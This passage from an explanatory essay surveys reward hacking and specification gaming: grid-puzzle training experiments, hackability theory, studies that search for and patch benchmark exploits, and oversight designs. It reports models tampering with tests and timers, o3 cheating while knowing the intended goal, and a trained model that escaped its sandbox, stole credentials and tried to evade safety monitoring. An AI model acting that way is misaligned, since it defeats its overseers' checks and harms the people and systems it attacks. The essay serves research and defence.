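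They first tested four existing models. In one puzzle, an agent can water tomato plants or use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden score, which suggests it exploited the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it apparently didn't exploit the bucket but also watered few plants.

Another puzzle is a tiny version of the boat race, with rewards for crossing arrows in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow, even after its reasoning had described this back-and-forth movement. Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track and scored higher on both the hidden measure (48.42 against 12.66) and the visible reward (24.07 against 9.43), so GPT-5-mini's loop was not a good way to raise even the visible reward.

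These models may not have known that they were supposed to complete laps. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. It still did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had not been told the goal, so the researchers conclude that the missing description was not the main problem. But telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal closed more than half the gap between the two models, so not knowing it probably mattered a good deal for that model.

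The training experiments are more informative about gaming. The researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, that had scored close to the minimum on the puzzles. During training, a model made several attempts at a puzzle, and the algorithm reinforced those that earned more than the others. In the boat race, the two largest models ended up repeating the loop, with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. That is almost as much visible reward as Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by going round the track.

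Çağatan and Zhao explain this as a failure to explore. A language model already understands the grid well enough to find a rewarding trick at once, and training then reinforces the trick before the model has ever completed a lap. Several standard remedies failed:

- Giving credit to individual steps instead of whole attempts made no difference.
- A prompt that urged the model to look for alternatives only delayed the trick.
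- A longer record of its own moves did not help the model notice that it was repeating itself.
- A small reward for randomness changed little, and a large one made the output incoherent.

Training still helped, however. In the puzzle with a hazardous shortcut and an occasional supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. Two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters each reached about 25 on the visible reward and 10 on the hidden score. The gap was roughly 15 points in both cases, but the larger model came much closer to what the designers wanted. Its training stopped early for lack of money, so its final scores could have been different.

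In an island puzzle, the agent loses a point for each step, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into the water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water because that lost fewer points than wandering about. This was poor learning rather than gaming, since the puzzle has no separate hidden score and reaching the goal would have earned much more.

Whether any of this carries over to coding agents is still an open question, which the researchers leave to later work.

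### Cheating that spreads beyond the test

A model that learns to exploit one faulty test may also exploit flaws in other tasks. An early study, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, found that models trained on flawed feedback did so in several experiments.

Richard Qi, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on a much larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable. An environment is a task together with the program that scores it. They wanted to see what a normal training run might produce if nobody had worked to prevent cheating.

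The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in training and then did much worse things in other tests. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its restricted computer, stole credentials, and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tried to get round safety monitoring and gave advice on biological weapons when a grader appeared to favour it. The same model before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

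The exercises imitated real incidents that the UK AI Security Institute, Hugging Face and OpenAI had reported. The researchers tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible contributor to such incidents. Comparing a model before and after training can't separate the effect of cheating from the general effect of further reinforcement learning. However, Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved wherever there was no obvious grader or no reward to gain by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task.

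That good behaviour makes the problem hard to detect. In a later assessment of the security incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has added tests for the behaviour, including a faulty security exercise with no permitted solution. The exercise closely resembles the design of Zhong and colleagues, but involves breaking into computers instead of writing code.

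Some models learn to cheat more easily than others. For EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, but teaching models to use the exploits through reinforcement learning was harder than they expected. Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. When trained on examples instead, GPT-OSS models carried cheating over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

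The instructions a model sees during training can also change what it learns. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. This is meant to teach the model to cheat when asked rather than in general. In its own work on the method, Anthropic cites other studies in which inoculation prompting reduced cheating during reinforcement learning and prevented training on a narrow bad behaviour from causing wider misbehaviour. Anthropic also reports that developers can't easily predict which instruction will work best, and that longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

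Models can learn to cheat even from training on solutions that contain no cheating. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why models still cheat, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model permission to write special answers for faulty tests, collected its solutions and removed every one that cheated. They then trained a model on the remaining solutions without giving it that permission, and it cheated far more than before. The model that wrote the honest solutions had presumably considered cheating in some of its reasoning, and the training reinforced that reasoning too.

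METR warns that punishing each cheat a monitor catches also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. OpenAI had already found that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes learned to cheat in less obvious ways. METR suggests using the monitor to find faults in the scoring code, then fixing them.

### Why a model cheats when it can describe the goal

The elevator scheduler had no information about the goal beyond the formula it optimised. But o3 could explain that its plan was not what the user wanted, and it went ahead anyway, so ignorance of the goal can't explain all of its cheating.

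Training can reinforce cheating even in a model that can identify the goal. o3 cheated in METR's tests even though its scores there earned no reward. The evaluators take this as evidence of habits it acquired in training, where higher scores did earn reward.

Faulty training environments are the most widely accepted explanation for why coding agents cheat, and they are easy to create by accident. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites an audit that found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a carefully reviewed set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI checked part of a well-known set of programming tasks and found that 18.8% of the tasks it checked had tests requiring something the instructions didn't mention. Both sets are used to test models rather than train them, but a model trained on similar problems could often earn reward only by guessing or cheating.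 The essay argues that faulty environments are probably not the full explanation, because developers have worked hard to repair them and the cheating continues.

A related explanation is that training seldom rewards a model for giving up. If an environment has no simulated user to report back to, the model gets no reward for admitting failure but occasionally gets one for trying again. Even if developers include some impossible tasks, a model may learn to admit failure only on short ones. GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less when they could call a person, which fits this explanation. But the same option reduced Opus 4.1's cheating much less. The essay's author also has no direct evidence of how companies simulate users.

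The model may also have learned to aim for whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to produce a random odd number, but a stray piece of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. A single answer is weak evidence of reward-seeking, so the paper introduces a way to measure the tendency.

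They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that the developer prefers its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

gap = (use of the style when the grader prefers it) − (use of the style when the developer prefers it).

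If the first copy used the style in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points, and the model's choices would match the grader's preference more than the developer's. Using opposed preferences matters because a model that learned only that graders like a style might generalise that preference to users.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed much less. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a tool that it then needed to finish the task. To check the method, the researchers measured a version of GPT-OSS that others had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points,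 against 33 for the unmodified model.

This is the best evidence that a model can know the goal and still pursue the score, but it comes from unfinished versions of a single model. Newer models show similar signs. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for Fable 5 describes a model that increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment. However, a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

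Some researchers describe the same pattern without assuming that the model thinks about a grader. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that training rewards apparent success, so models learn to make their work look successful. It also reports that models barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing, though it says this probably has partly separate causes.

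The most speculative explanation in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* is desperation. Anthropic's researchers found internal activity resembling desperation when a model repeatedly failed the same tests, and linked it to cheating. Training works best on problems that a model usually fails, so this state may be common in training, and when an attempt succeeds, training may reinforce the state along with the solution. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents submit several times and see which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%. A reader of the essay objects that trying unusual methods is a sensible response to being stuck, and that the real problem is which methods the model tries.

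Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations without seeing the training environments. According to the essay, four to ten people with a fair sample of 10% or 20% of the environments could probably find the cause in a month or two by reading the scoring code and the models' reasoning.

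## What the cases share, and how to test an objective

In each of the main cases, the optimiser improved its score by changing something the score left out. The table compares these cases and includes the elevator story as a thought experiment. The last column distinguishes gaming the definition of the score from tampering with the measurement.

| Case | Measure | What it left out | How the optimiser used the gap | Gaming or tampering |
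|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator scheduler | Average wait of people who boarded | People who never boarded | Admitted nobody | Gaming |
| Highway controller | Average speed of cars | How long each car had waited | Stopped cars on the ramp | Gaming |
| English A&E departments | Time from handover to departure | Time in the ambulance | Kept patients outside | Gaming |
| Phoenix VA hospital | Wait from the booking, or from the date the patient wanted | Requests that nobody had entered | Held back requests and entered false dates | Both |
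| GenProg, sorting program | Whether the output was in order | Whether the items were still there | Returned an empty list | Gaming |
| GenProg, stored answers | Match with files of correct answers | Whether the files were intact | Deleted the files | Tampering |
| Ofria's digital organisms | Copying rate in a separate test | Copying rate outside the test | Stopped copying during the test | Gaming |
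| Bicycle | Metres gained towards the goal | Metres lost | Rode in circles | Gaming |
| Racing boat | Points for hitting targets | Finishing the race | Circled in a lagoon | Gaming |
| Robot hand | People's judgement of a camera image | Depth | Hovered between the camera and the object | Borderline |
| o3's fast program | Recorded running time and match with a stored answer | Whether the program calculated anything | Returned the stored answer and interfered with the timer | Tampering |

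A better formula could have prevented most of the gaming but not the tampering. Staff at the Phoenix hospital did both. Some gamed the rule for when the clock started by leaving requests off the list, while schedulers tampered with the record by falsely entering the date of a free slot as the date the patient wanted.

The cases also differ in whether doing the intended task could have earned the same score. A correct sorting program passes every test that can be passed by outputting an empty list, so a stronger optimiser might have found one. But at the highway merge, a stronger optimiser would only have blocked the ramp more reliably.

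Most of these optimisers could not represent the intended goal, so designers could convey it only through the score, the simulator or the list of permitted actions. Hospital staff and o3 could describe the goal, which gives designers more ways to influence them. Some managers refused to game their targets, and stricter instructions nearly stopped GPT-5's cheating in one test. But understanding the goal did not stop o3 from cheating, and it may help an optimiser make its cheating look legitimate.

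### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues ask when a designer can rule out such failures in advance. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It either cleans a room or leaves it, so it has eight possible policies. Suppose each clean room is really worth 1 point, but the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable because the robot can raise its proxy score only by cleaning at least one more of those two rooms. It can lose at most 1 point by leaving the kitchen, so the true total never falls. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although two clean rooms are really worth twice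 as much as one.

Ignoring differences between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the designer uses a proxy that gives 1 point for every room cleaned. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, any two are worth at least 2.5, which is more than any single room, so cleaning more rooms is always better. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the attic and bedroom together still score 2 points on the proxy to the kitchen's 1, but they are really worth only 2.5.

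Even the safe proxies fail if the robot can act at random. One of them rewards only the attic and the bedroom, although each room is really worth 1 point. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on this proxy and 1 on the true reward. If it instead cleans only the attic, on one randomly chosen day in ten, its expected proxy score rises to 0.1 but its expected true reward falls to 0.1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that designing a cleverer proxy does not avoid this. In any finite environment, if the set of policies includes all stochastic policies and neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

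The argument is easiest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start of a run and remember the result. If the proxy is unhackable, some policy is best on both rewards and some policy is worst on both. If we rescale each reward's returns so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, an agent that follows the best policy with probability λ, and the worst policy otherwise, gets exactly λ on both scales.

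Suppose another policy gets 0.7 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward. The mixture with λ = 0.55 gets 0.55 on both. Switching from the mixture to this policy raises the proxy return from 0.55 to 0.7 but lowers the true return from 0.55 to 0.4, so the proxy is hackable. To avoid this, every policy must have the same rescaled return on both rewards, which means both rewards rank the policies identically.

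A policy that depends only on the current state can't remember a coin toss, so the full proof takes another route. An expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a).

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy is expected to do so, with later visits counting for less. If an agent can slightly raise or lower all its action probabilities, it can shift these visit counts in every direction the environment allows. So if two rewards rank policies differently, some small change raises one sum and lowers the other. The same reasoning applies to the set of all policies with close to the best proxy score, so a designer can't avoid the problem by considering only well-trained agents.

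The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never act at random, because an unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A designer can find one by gradually altering the true reward until it reverses the order of two policies. The two must tie before their order reverses, and a tie reverses nothing. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. They always do if there are only two policies, and a proxy can then only agree with the true reward, reverse it or be constant. Even with this correction, the result has limited practical use because the designer must know the true reward to construct the safe proxy.

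The elevator's average wait is a ratio, not a sum of rewards, since the scheduler affects the number of passengers the total wait is divided by. The definition of hackability still applies, because in the ten-passenger example, switching from the working elevator to the motionless one improves the average but leaves everybody stranded. The theorem doesn't apply directly, as its proof relies on the weighted sum. The coin-toss argument still works if the programmer calculates an average for each run and then averages over runs.

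Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies that expose the problem are ones that no training would reach. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes would earn a high true reward but no credit for dishes if it solved climate change, which it is very unlikely to do. A hackable proxy may therefore never cause trouble, especially under limited optimisation, although only an unhackable one guarantees that no hacking will occur. They conclude that designers have to restrict the possible policies, control how hard an agent optimises, or find an approach that doesn't optimise a reward.

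### Tests before the optimiser starts

Nearly every proxy can be hacked in principle, so a designer needs to find out which exploits an optimiser could easily find. The easiest way is to write down a few absurd policies and score them by hand. The first to score is the policy of doing nothing, because it would have exposed the flaw in the elevator's objective at once. For the boat, the designer could have scored a policy that hits the same three targets forever, and for the sorting program, one that returns an empty list.

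The designer also has to decide where doing nothing belongs in the ranking. An idle elevator should rank last, but a parked car should rank above one that crashes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* used only arithmetic to compare how nine published rewards score a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score.

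If the score is an average or a percentage, the designer should check whether the optimiser can affect who is in the denominator. One way is to delete the worst case from some sample data and recalculate. If the score improves, as the elevator's average does, the optimiser can gain by dropping people.

The point at which the clock starts needs a similar check. If staff can delay the recorded start of a wait by not writing it down, as they could in Phoenix, the recorded wait can fall while the real one rises. It is safer to start the clock at an event that the organisation being measured doesn't control, such as the arrival of an ambulance.

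The score should include unfinished cases, counting each wait as the time elapsed so far, because they may include the longest waits, as they did in Phoenix. Scoring the same policy over both a short and a long period also helps to reveal people it never serves, since their waits grow with the length of the test.

Designers should then pair the measure with another that the likely exploit would make worse. They could pair average speed at the highway merge with the number of cars that get through, and average waiting time with the number of people delivered. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* gives an example from California, where companies testing self-driving cars report how far the cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the car leaves autonomous mode or a safety driver takes over. A company could increase this distance by telling its drivers to take over less often,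 but the distance between collisions would then probably shorten.

The second measure has to cover the people who could be made worse off. The English eye clinic cut waits for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments. Pairing the average wait with the number of new patients seen would not have revealed those delays, so the clinic needed a measure of follow-up care.

### Checks while it runs

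At least one measure should stay out of the optimisation. Surveys of A&E patients served as that measure in England, as did hidden scores in the grid puzzles. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) took the same precaution with models that could cheat by writing answers to match visible tests, and measured their real ability on tests held out from training.

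A separate measure loses its value once designers use it to adjust the objective. Researchers explained how they had designed eight of the driving rewards, and in all eight cases they had used trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at its driving, changed the reward and tried again until the result was satisfactory. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* warns that this process can tune the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. The designers probably then train the final agent for longer than any trial version. In Riverraid, the proxy and the true reward diverged with longer training, so an objective that looked sound in short trials could fail in the final run.

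Someone also has to look at what the optimiser is doing. The best-score graph for the Tsukuba robots looked normal, and only the video showed them flying away. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work by AI agents, had language models read every run, and people then checked each suspected exploit against the commands, the instructions and the grading code. It counted an exploit only if the agent's commands made the purpose clear, whatever the agent had written about its reasoning. It excluded eleven borderline cases, including one where an agent ran measurements through an edited copy of a checker. This standard doesn't rely on a model admitting that it cheated, but it may miss cheating when the commands look legitimate.

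Looking at behaviour only helps if the people responsible act on what they see. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but users preferred it in direct comparisons and the company went ahead.

Designers can also search for bad outcomes that score highly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. It suggests starting with methods that generate critical driving situations automatically.

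Other AI models can search for exploits in the tasks given to coding agents. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three models to cheat on 1,860 computer tasks without seeing the grading code, and found exploits for 409 of them, or 22%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, let an AI agent study how ten well-known benchmarks worked. It got close to full marks on nine of them without solving a single task. Both searches measured what a model could do when it was trying to cheat, and most agents will not try as hard. Finding no exploits is weaker evidence than finding some, because a stronger optimiser may find what the search missed.

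The remaining step is to limit how strongly a system optimises the proxy. In Riverraid, stopping early would have kept most of the benefit, and on the highway, a penalty for straying from human-like driving kept the ramp open. Skalse and colleagues also mention quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few options in a trusted set instead of always taking the top one. Suppose that one in 1,000 schedules an engineer might try never admits anyone, and that this schedule has the best score. A full optimiser always chooses it. A quantilizer that picks from the best tenth has 100 schedules, so it picks the one that admits nobody 1% of the time. However, it also seldom picks the best schedule that does admit passengers.

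### Constraints and penalties

When a test exposes unacceptable behaviour, the designer can forbid it or penalise it. The Amsterdam elevator agents show the advantage of forbidding it. One agent was allowed to send no car to a call, and sometimes did so despite a penalty of 100 points. The other had to choose at least one car, so it could not ignore a call.

A penalty needs a weight, and a sensible weight can be hard to find. Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point for completing a 10-kilometre trip and 0 for staying parked, and loses c points for a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when the car completes c trips for every crash, which works out at

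10 × (c + 0.5) kilometres per crash.

With c = 9, the reward favours driving as long as the car goes more than 95 kilometres between crashes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* did this calculation for the nine published rewards. Even the strictest would favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, based on a rough estimate of those drivers' crash rate. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

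Raising the penalty creates the opposite problem. The penalty c would have to be about 100,000 to require a million kilometres between crashes. An untrained agent that crashed on half its drives would then lose about 50,000 points per drive on average, and would quickly learn to stay parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper level as the agent improves.

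Forbidding a behaviour avoids having to choose a weight for it, but the rule has to apply to what the optimiser does, not just to what is measured. Ofria's filter was strict, but it applied only to the copying rate in the test, and the organisms evolved to get round it. Rules such as "every call gets a car" or "the agent can't write to the test files" leave less room for this because they remove the option itself.

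Such rules suit behaviour that is never acceptable and easy to recognise. Few elevator designers would accept a controller that took passengers to the wrong floor, so a rule can forbid it. But a rule that nobody may wait more than a minute would be impossible to keep in an overloaded building, where a penalty that grows with the wait would still reward the controller for shortening waits. A fixed limit also has the weakness of England's four-hour target, which gave hospitals no reason to hurry once a patient had waited longer than that.

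### Patching loopholes as they appear

Many people respond to specification gaming by closing each loophole when somebody finds it, and this often works. The NHS made sure hospitals could gain no more than 15 minutes by holding patients in ambulances, and Sims stopped tall creatures from scoring by falling over. Krakovna argues that patching doesn't scale because there are so many known examples. But those examples come from many different systems, so they don't show how many loopholes a single objective has, or whether a persistent designer could close them all.

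Experiments on AI benchmarks give more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues had one agent look for exploits and another patch them. A single patch nearly always stopped the exploit that prompted it. But when the attacker searched again, the share of tasks it could cheat on had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. Many of the others had basic design faults that code patches could not fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

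Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% in the four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero in two of them. Wang and colleagues had chosen these four because the first patch worked well on them. A result of zero also means only that the same attacker could find no more attacks that worked.

Zeng and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the final attackers had taken no part in the repairs. They first moved the grading to a separate place the agent could not alter. A weaker model then searched for exploits and patched them for up to 15 rounds. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, succeeded on 102 tasks.

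| Stage | Cheated without seeing the grading code | Cheated after reading the grading code | Passed when not asked to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Grading moved | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Against an attacker that couldn't read the grading code, most of the improvement came from moving the grading and from the first two rounds. The next 13 rounds lowered the cheating rate by only about 6 percentage points. After 15 rounds, an attacker that could read the code cheated in most of its attempts, although the rate was still falling.

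One task was to fix a fault in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. After the first patch, the attacker disabled a function that the tests used to compare numbers. The repair added a new function, and the attacker overwrote that one too. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early, and each led to another repair. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts to cheat the final version, but succeeded in all three against a version repaired only once, based on attacks collected beforehand.

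Patches can also do harm. A grader that rejects everything is impossible to cheat, just as an elevator that admits nobody has no recorded waits. Zeng and colleagues therefore accepted a patch only if known honest solutions still passed and a new solver could complete the task. Without these and other checks on the patches, Opus 5's success after reading the grading code fell slightly further, to 57.5%, but its pass rate on ordinary attempts dropped from 91.2% to 71.2%.

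Krakovna's argument is therefore too strong for a narrow task with an isolated grader, where repeated patching removed most of the easy exploits. It is much more convincing when the optimiser has information about how the grading works. It also applies to objectives such as good hospital care, where nobody has a set of correct answers for testing each patch.

### Rewards learned from human judgement

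A designer can ask people which behaviour they prefer and learn a reward from their answers, instead of writing a formula and patching it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method for this, developed jointly with DeepMind. The agent begins by acting at random. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The program fits a reward function to all the choices so far, and the agent trains on that reward. The person then compares more pairs of clips, mostly those where the program's prediction of which is better is least certain.

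A common way to fit the reward is to assume that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the total reward that the learned function gives each clip. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The program adjusts the function until its predictions fit the answers.

With this method, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same task by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip. The method suits this task because a backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula.

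The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object came from the same project. The learned reward had no information about grasping beyond what the evaluators saw, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help them judge depth. This patch improved the evaluators' view without changing the reward formula. A second camera or a sensor that detected whether the object had moved with the hand would have provided a separate measure.

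Krakovna and colleagues point out that further feedback can correct errors in a learned reward, but they also raise a harder problem. If people rate a traffic system on how well it gets them to their destinations, it could earn good ratings either by giving better directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Asking the same people for more ratings might not distinguish between the two.

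GPT-4o's flattery had a similar source. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The new reward and the update's other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

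Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before anyone relies on it. For the robot hand, that would mean testing whether it could lift the object, no matter how highly the evaluators had rated its performance.

### Appeals, audits and the last judge

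A speculative proposal from 2026 treats reward hacking as a problem of institutional design. Any single grader will have faults, so it would surround the agent with several fallible checks that can correct one another, rather like a legal system.

The first of these is a right of appeal. An agent that finds a task impossible, or a test wrong, could stop and say so, with evidence that somebody else can check. To discourage false appeals, it would also state the probability q that its appeal will succeed and receive a reward of

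1 − (q − x)²,

where x is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose an appeal really has a 30% chance. An agent that states 30% can expect 0.79 points, while one that states 90% can expect only 0.43, so exaggeration doesn't pay. The designers would also plant some impossible tasks and penalise the agent for not appealing, because otherwise it might learn never to risk an appeal.

After each task, the agent would report whether it had cheated and earn a separate reward for an accurate report. A grader with an archive of past exploits would check for cheating independently. If the two disagreed, a reviewer with more time and computing power would investigate, and people would settle the hardest cases. Random audits would cover some of the runs in which the agent and grader agreed that nothing was wrong.

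Parts of this proposal have some support. Giving GPT-5 the option to stop and call a person greatly reduced its cheating on impossible software tasks, although the option had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that a grader that changes after each attack works better than one that designers patch once. Bevan and Hood recommended random hospital visits for much the same reason that the proposal includes random audits.

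The design also creates new scores to exploit. If the reward for honest reports also influenced how the agent did the task, the agent could learn to cheat in small ways to have something to report. The designers would have to keep the two rewards separate during training. An agent might also admit a minor cheat to distract from a serious one, so a report would have to be complete to earn its reward.

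Adding judges also doesn't supply information that none of them has. If people can't tell whether a piece of work is good, the reviewer has nothing reliable to learn from, and the agent and all its graders could come to share the same mistake. The VA also had written rules and inspectors, but investigators uncovered the long waits in Phoenix by comparing the official figures with patients' files and unofficial lists, which the scheduling targets had never covered.
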